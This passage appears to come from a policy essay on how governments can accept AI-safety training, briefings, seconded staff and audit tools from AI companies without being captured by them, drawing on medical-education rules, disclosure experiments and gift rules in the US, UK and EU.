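Drug companies help pay for some of the courses that American doctors take throughout their careers. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) sets conditions for the organisations that run accredited courses. Its *Standard 2* (2026) bars companies that sell health products from influencing the planning, choice of teachers, teaching or evaluation, and bars teachers from promoting products. *Standard 4* (2026) lets companies contribute money or equipment, but the organiser must decide whether to accept it and how to use it.

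ACCME's *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020) also bar companies' owners and employees from teaching, with a few exceptions. One exception allows a company's technician to show doctors how to use a medical device safely, but not to recommend whether or when to use it. Governments could apply the same distinction to AI by letting a company's engineer show officials how to run a model and read its logs, but not advise them on whether to buy it or what test score should count as safe.

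Independent teaching can also reach a very large audience. Accredited organisers received a record $3.7 billion in 2024, 55 percent of it from registration fees, while support from companies fell by 5 percent (ACCME, 2025). In 2025, according to ACCME, their income was about $3.85 billion and they recorded 57.5 million learner interactions. That is roughly $67 per interaction, which most agencies can afford.

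These totals don't show whether the rules keep bias out of the classroom. Graham (2025), writing about biomedical research, called for more evaluation of safeguards other than disclosure. An organiser that hopes for another grant next year may avoid subjects the sponsor dislikes without breaking any rule.

A sponsor can still influence which subjects get a course even when independent authors write it, as with Apolitical's Google-funded courses. Applying the medical model to AI would be safer if companies paid into a common fund and an independent board decided which courses to commission, including courses on how to investigate the companies.

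### Telling officials who paid

Disclosure costs almost nothing, and governments and professions use it widely. In theory, officials who know that a company paid for a lesson will believe it a little less. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a test of this idea that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran in 2005. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had better information. The volunteers earned more when their guesses were accurate. So did some advisers, but others earned more when the guess was too high.

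Cain reports the experiment in detail in his doctoral thesis. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested $16.48. Those who were paid for high guesses suggested $20.16 if the guesser didn't know about the payment and $24.16 if a note revealed it. Guessers who saw the note discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for guessers who weren't told about the same conflict.

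Advisers may have felt less responsible for people who had been warned, or may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount their advice. The jars were not an ideal test because people tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth by accident. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with house prices in Pittsburgh, and guessers again earned less when they knew about the conflict. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews many later experiments. In a separate replication of the house-price study, Sah confirmed that disclosure made advisers more biased. She found little effect on the guesses, but when she combined the two studies, guessers were worse off with disclosure.

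Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. In one experiment that Sah reviews, volunteers chose between two prize draws, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers would win something only if the volunteer picked the worse draw. When these advisers recommended it without disclosing their interest, 52 percent of volunteers took the advice. The share was 81 percent when the advisers disclosed their interest, even though the volunteers trusted the advice less. The volunteers felt uncomfortable about implying that the adviser was biased or depriving the adviser of a prize.

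Small changes removed much of the pressure to comply. In a follow-up, 84 percent of volunteers complied when the adviser told them about the conflict, but only 52 percent did when a third party told them. In another, compliance fell from 88 to 50 percent once volunteers could change their choice after the adviser had left. So the agency, rather than the visiting speaker, should tell officials who paid for a class. Officials should also wait until the speaker has left before making any decision on the subject of the class.

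Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect or when people can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Most biased experts believe what they are saying, as company engineers probably do. An AI company that teaches the same agency every year risks its reputation only if the agency can eventually discover that a lesson was misleading.

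Disclosure works best on people who can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to be paid when the people they advised guessed accurately or when they guessed high. When the choice was secret, 63 percent chose to be paid for high guesses, but only 33 percent did when they had to disclose it, and guessers were then more than twice as likely to be right. A company can't stop having an interest in its own products, but a university or charity can turn down the company's money. Requiring every trainer to name its funders could therefore do more to change who pays for courses than to help officials correct for bias.

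### Recusal, rival teachers and a levy

Recusal, which keeps people out of decisions that their conflict of interest affects, is hard to apply when the conflict affects much of a person's job, as Matt Clifford's did at ARIA. Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they take certain industry jobs or lobby their old colleagues. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that officials can see how the industry has treated their predecessors, so they and the companies don't need an explicit deal. Measures against bribery therefore do little to prevent these unspoken deals. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that closing the revolving door could solve the problem but would create other inefficiencies. In AI, one likely inefficiency is that good engineers would refuse government jobs that shut them out of the industry for two years.

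Agencies could also invite several teachers who disagree with each other. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave less weight to a biased adviser when they also heard from an unbiased one. The effect appeared only when people heard both at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the biased advice was slanted. An agency that invites a company in January and its critics in June would probably lose much of the benefit.

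Rival companies are a weaker check than independent experts because they may leave out the same things. Suppose each of three companies has a 60 percent chance of omitting a particular weakness from its lesson. If they decide independently, the chance that all three omit it is only 22 percent. If the same reason, such as the cost of fixing the weakness, drives all three decisions, the chance is still 60 percent, and officials are no more likely to hear about the weakness from three companies than from one.

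The state can avoid many of these problems by funding the teaching through taxes or a compulsory levy on AI companies. With a levy, companies pay but the government chooses the teachers. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for work on AI and more technical expertise in government. The cost need not be large. If a two-week course cost €5,000 a person, the EU could train all 36 people in its evaluation unit for €180,000, which a levy on ten companies would cover at €18,000 each.

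The EU charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for supervising them, up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected the mistake. A levy to fund officials' AI training could face similar challenges.

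| Safeguard | Where governments or professions have tried it | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exclusion | Tobacco control | Goes with stronger policies, but the cause is unclear | Officials lose facts that only companies have |
| Company money, independent control | US medical education | Used on a large scale; little research on whether it reduces bias | Sponsors may give less |
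| Disclosure | Medicine, finance, government | Can backfire; helps when teachers can refuse the money | False reassurance |
| Recusal and cooling-off | Most governments | Job prospects affected patent examiners' decisions but explained little about nursing home inspections | Fewer experts in government |
| Competing teachers | Mainly laboratory experiments | Works under nearly ideal conditions | Officials' time |
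| State or levy funding | Finance and online platforms, for supervision in general | Removes the company's control; effect on AI overseers untested | Public money, delays and legal disputes |

### What the rules allow today

US federal ethics rules count free training as a gift. Executive branch employees generally can't accept gifts from a company that their agency regulates or buys from, unless each is worth $20 or less and the total from that company is no more than $50 a year. But two exclusions probably cover much of what AI companies offer. Benefits open to the public or to all government employees don't count as gifts, so an official can take a free online course that anyone can join. Benefits that the government obtains under a contract don't count either, which would normally cover training included in a software purchase.

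Federal law also lets government employees accept contributions towards their training from tax-exempt charities if their agency approves. A company that donates to such a charity can therefore help fund lessons that it might not have been allowed to give officials directly. The agency must be satisfied that accepting won't compromise the employee's work, but the rules don't specifically require it to trace the charity's donors. Congress has separate gift rules, which allow free training if it is in the interest of the House or Senate.

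US rules are stricter about borrowed staff. Agencies generally can't accept unpaid work, and the main federal programme for borrowing staff covers other governments, universities and some nonprofits, but not companies. The Defense Department has its own exchange programme with companies, which keep paying the employees they send. Those employees must follow the main conflict-of-interest laws for federal staff and can't have access to non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their company.

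In Britain, the Civil Service Code bars officials from accepting gifts, hospitality or other benefits that people might reasonably think compromise their judgement. Departments decide how to apply this test. It could cover a company's course, but a class offered to every civil servant hardly looks like a favour to any one of them. Departments can also take secondees from companies, as the Treasury does. For up to two years after leaving, officials may need permission to take certain jobs, and the most senior usually can't lobby government during that time.

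European Commission staff need permission to accept gifts. The Commission's guidelines presume permission for gifts worth up to €50, require staff to request it for gifts worth between €50 and €150, and forbid gifts worth more. If it were priced, a two-hour class could easily fall below €50. The Commission takes its seconded experts from public administrations or, exceptionally, from bodies such as independent universities, so an AI company can't normally lend it an employee under this scheme.

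All three governments judge free training mainly by its value to the official and who provided it. An excellent course worth €200 may therefore fail these tests, while a free webinar can pass even if it omits half the dangers of a product. Governments could address this with a public register of any teaching that overseers receive about safety tests, AI rules or purchases. Each entry would name the teacher and all the funders and include the course materials, whatever the course cost. Lessons that teach clerks to write prompts wouldn't need an entry, which would keep the register short enough to read.

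### Who else could teach

Some public bodies already offer training that is closer to oversight. A 2022 US law requires the federal government to train the staff who buy and manage its technology in the benefits and risks of AI. The General Services Administration has worked with university teachers to run courses for federal staff. The European Data Protection Board published two sets of training materials on AI in June 2025, one for people with a legal background and one for technical staff. Greece's data protection authority had asked for the project, and outside experts wrote the materials. UNESCO and the Dutch regulator for digital infrastructure have also worked, with EU funding, to prepare national authorities to supervise AI.

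These programmes give governments an alternative to company courses, but they can't supply a company's unpublished test results. Public teachers may also have a slant. For example, a government that has promised voters faster services through AI may prefer a course that encourages staff to use AI.

Philanthropies and campaigners also have their own views. In Ethiopia, the food and drug agency worked with civil society groups on workshops that taught senior officials to protect tobacco policy, according to Assunta and Dela Rosa. Those groups had no commercial interest in tobacco, but they wanted the officials to reject cooperation with the industry. Foundations that worry about AI catastrophe, such as the one behind the Horizon fellowships, and civil rights groups that focus on discrimination have priorities too. Governments should also ask these teachers to name their funders and publish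 their materials, and should not treat a lack of commercial interest as proof of balance.

### Four offers

If an AI company offers 500 clerks a free class in writing prompts, the government should generally accept. The clerks have no power over the company, and untrained staff may paste private information into a chatbot or trust a false answer. A manager should check that the class covers these mistakes and doesn't present the company's product as the only option. If the agency is about to choose a chatbot, it should postpone the class, because the clerks' enthusiasm could influence the buyers. Nearly excluding the company or imposing a long cooling-off period would do far more harm than the class likely would.

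When a scientist at an AI company offers to brief government testers, the testers should usually accept that too, but with more care. The scientist may know why a model behaves differently in a test, or how to get the best performance from it. Before the briefing, the testers should write down their own threat model and test plan. They should then ask for a list of every relevant test the company ran, including the failures, so that they don't see only examples chosen to support the scientist's presentation. The scientist should explain how the model works but should not tell the testers what result would be good enough.

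An independent expert should attend the same briefing and reply to the scientist on the spot. The testers should wait until both have left before changing their plan, and record their reasons for any changes. They also must not reveal their unpublished test questions to the scientist, even if this makes the conversation awkward, because the company could use them to train the model to pass.

The third offer is an employee on loan to help draft AI safety rules. The government should refuse, even if the company pays the salary and the employee is honest. Recusal wouldn't work, because almost every sentence of the draft could affect the employer. Disclosure would warn colleagues about the conflict but wouldn't give them the knowledge to correct a slanted definition. In a US federal agency, the conflict-of-interest law would normally rule out the assignment anyway.

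The government can get the same expertise in safer ways. It can hire an engineer, borrow one from a university, or send the company written questions and publish its answers alongside those of its rivals and critics. It could also borrow the company's engineer for unrelated work, as long as she has no access to the draft rules or to information about other AI companies. Officials who can't write a rule without a company employee's help will probably struggle to enforce it after she leaves.

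Finally, suppose the company offers a free software tool that audits AI systems for faults. An agency may save months by using it, but every audit would then depend on what the company chose to look for. The agency should accept only if its own staff or an outside expert can read the code, change the tests and run the tool without sending results to the company. The tool should never be the only one the agency uses on the company's own models.

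The agency should also test the tool on systems in which independent experts have planted faults, including kinds that the company's instructions don't mention. Suppose the company says its tool catches 95 percent of faults. The experts plant 30 faults, 15 of kinds that the instructions mention and 15 of kinds that they don't. The tool finds 14 of the first 15 but only 5 of the others, for a success rate of 63 percent. The agency then knows that it needs a second tool for the kinds of faults that the instructions leave out.

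Even if the tool finds all of 20 randomly chosen faults, it could still miss up to about 14 percent of similar faults, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it finds all of 60, that limit falls to about 5 percent. The agency should repeat the test whenever the company updates the tool, and the agreement should let the agency publish whatever the tool missed.
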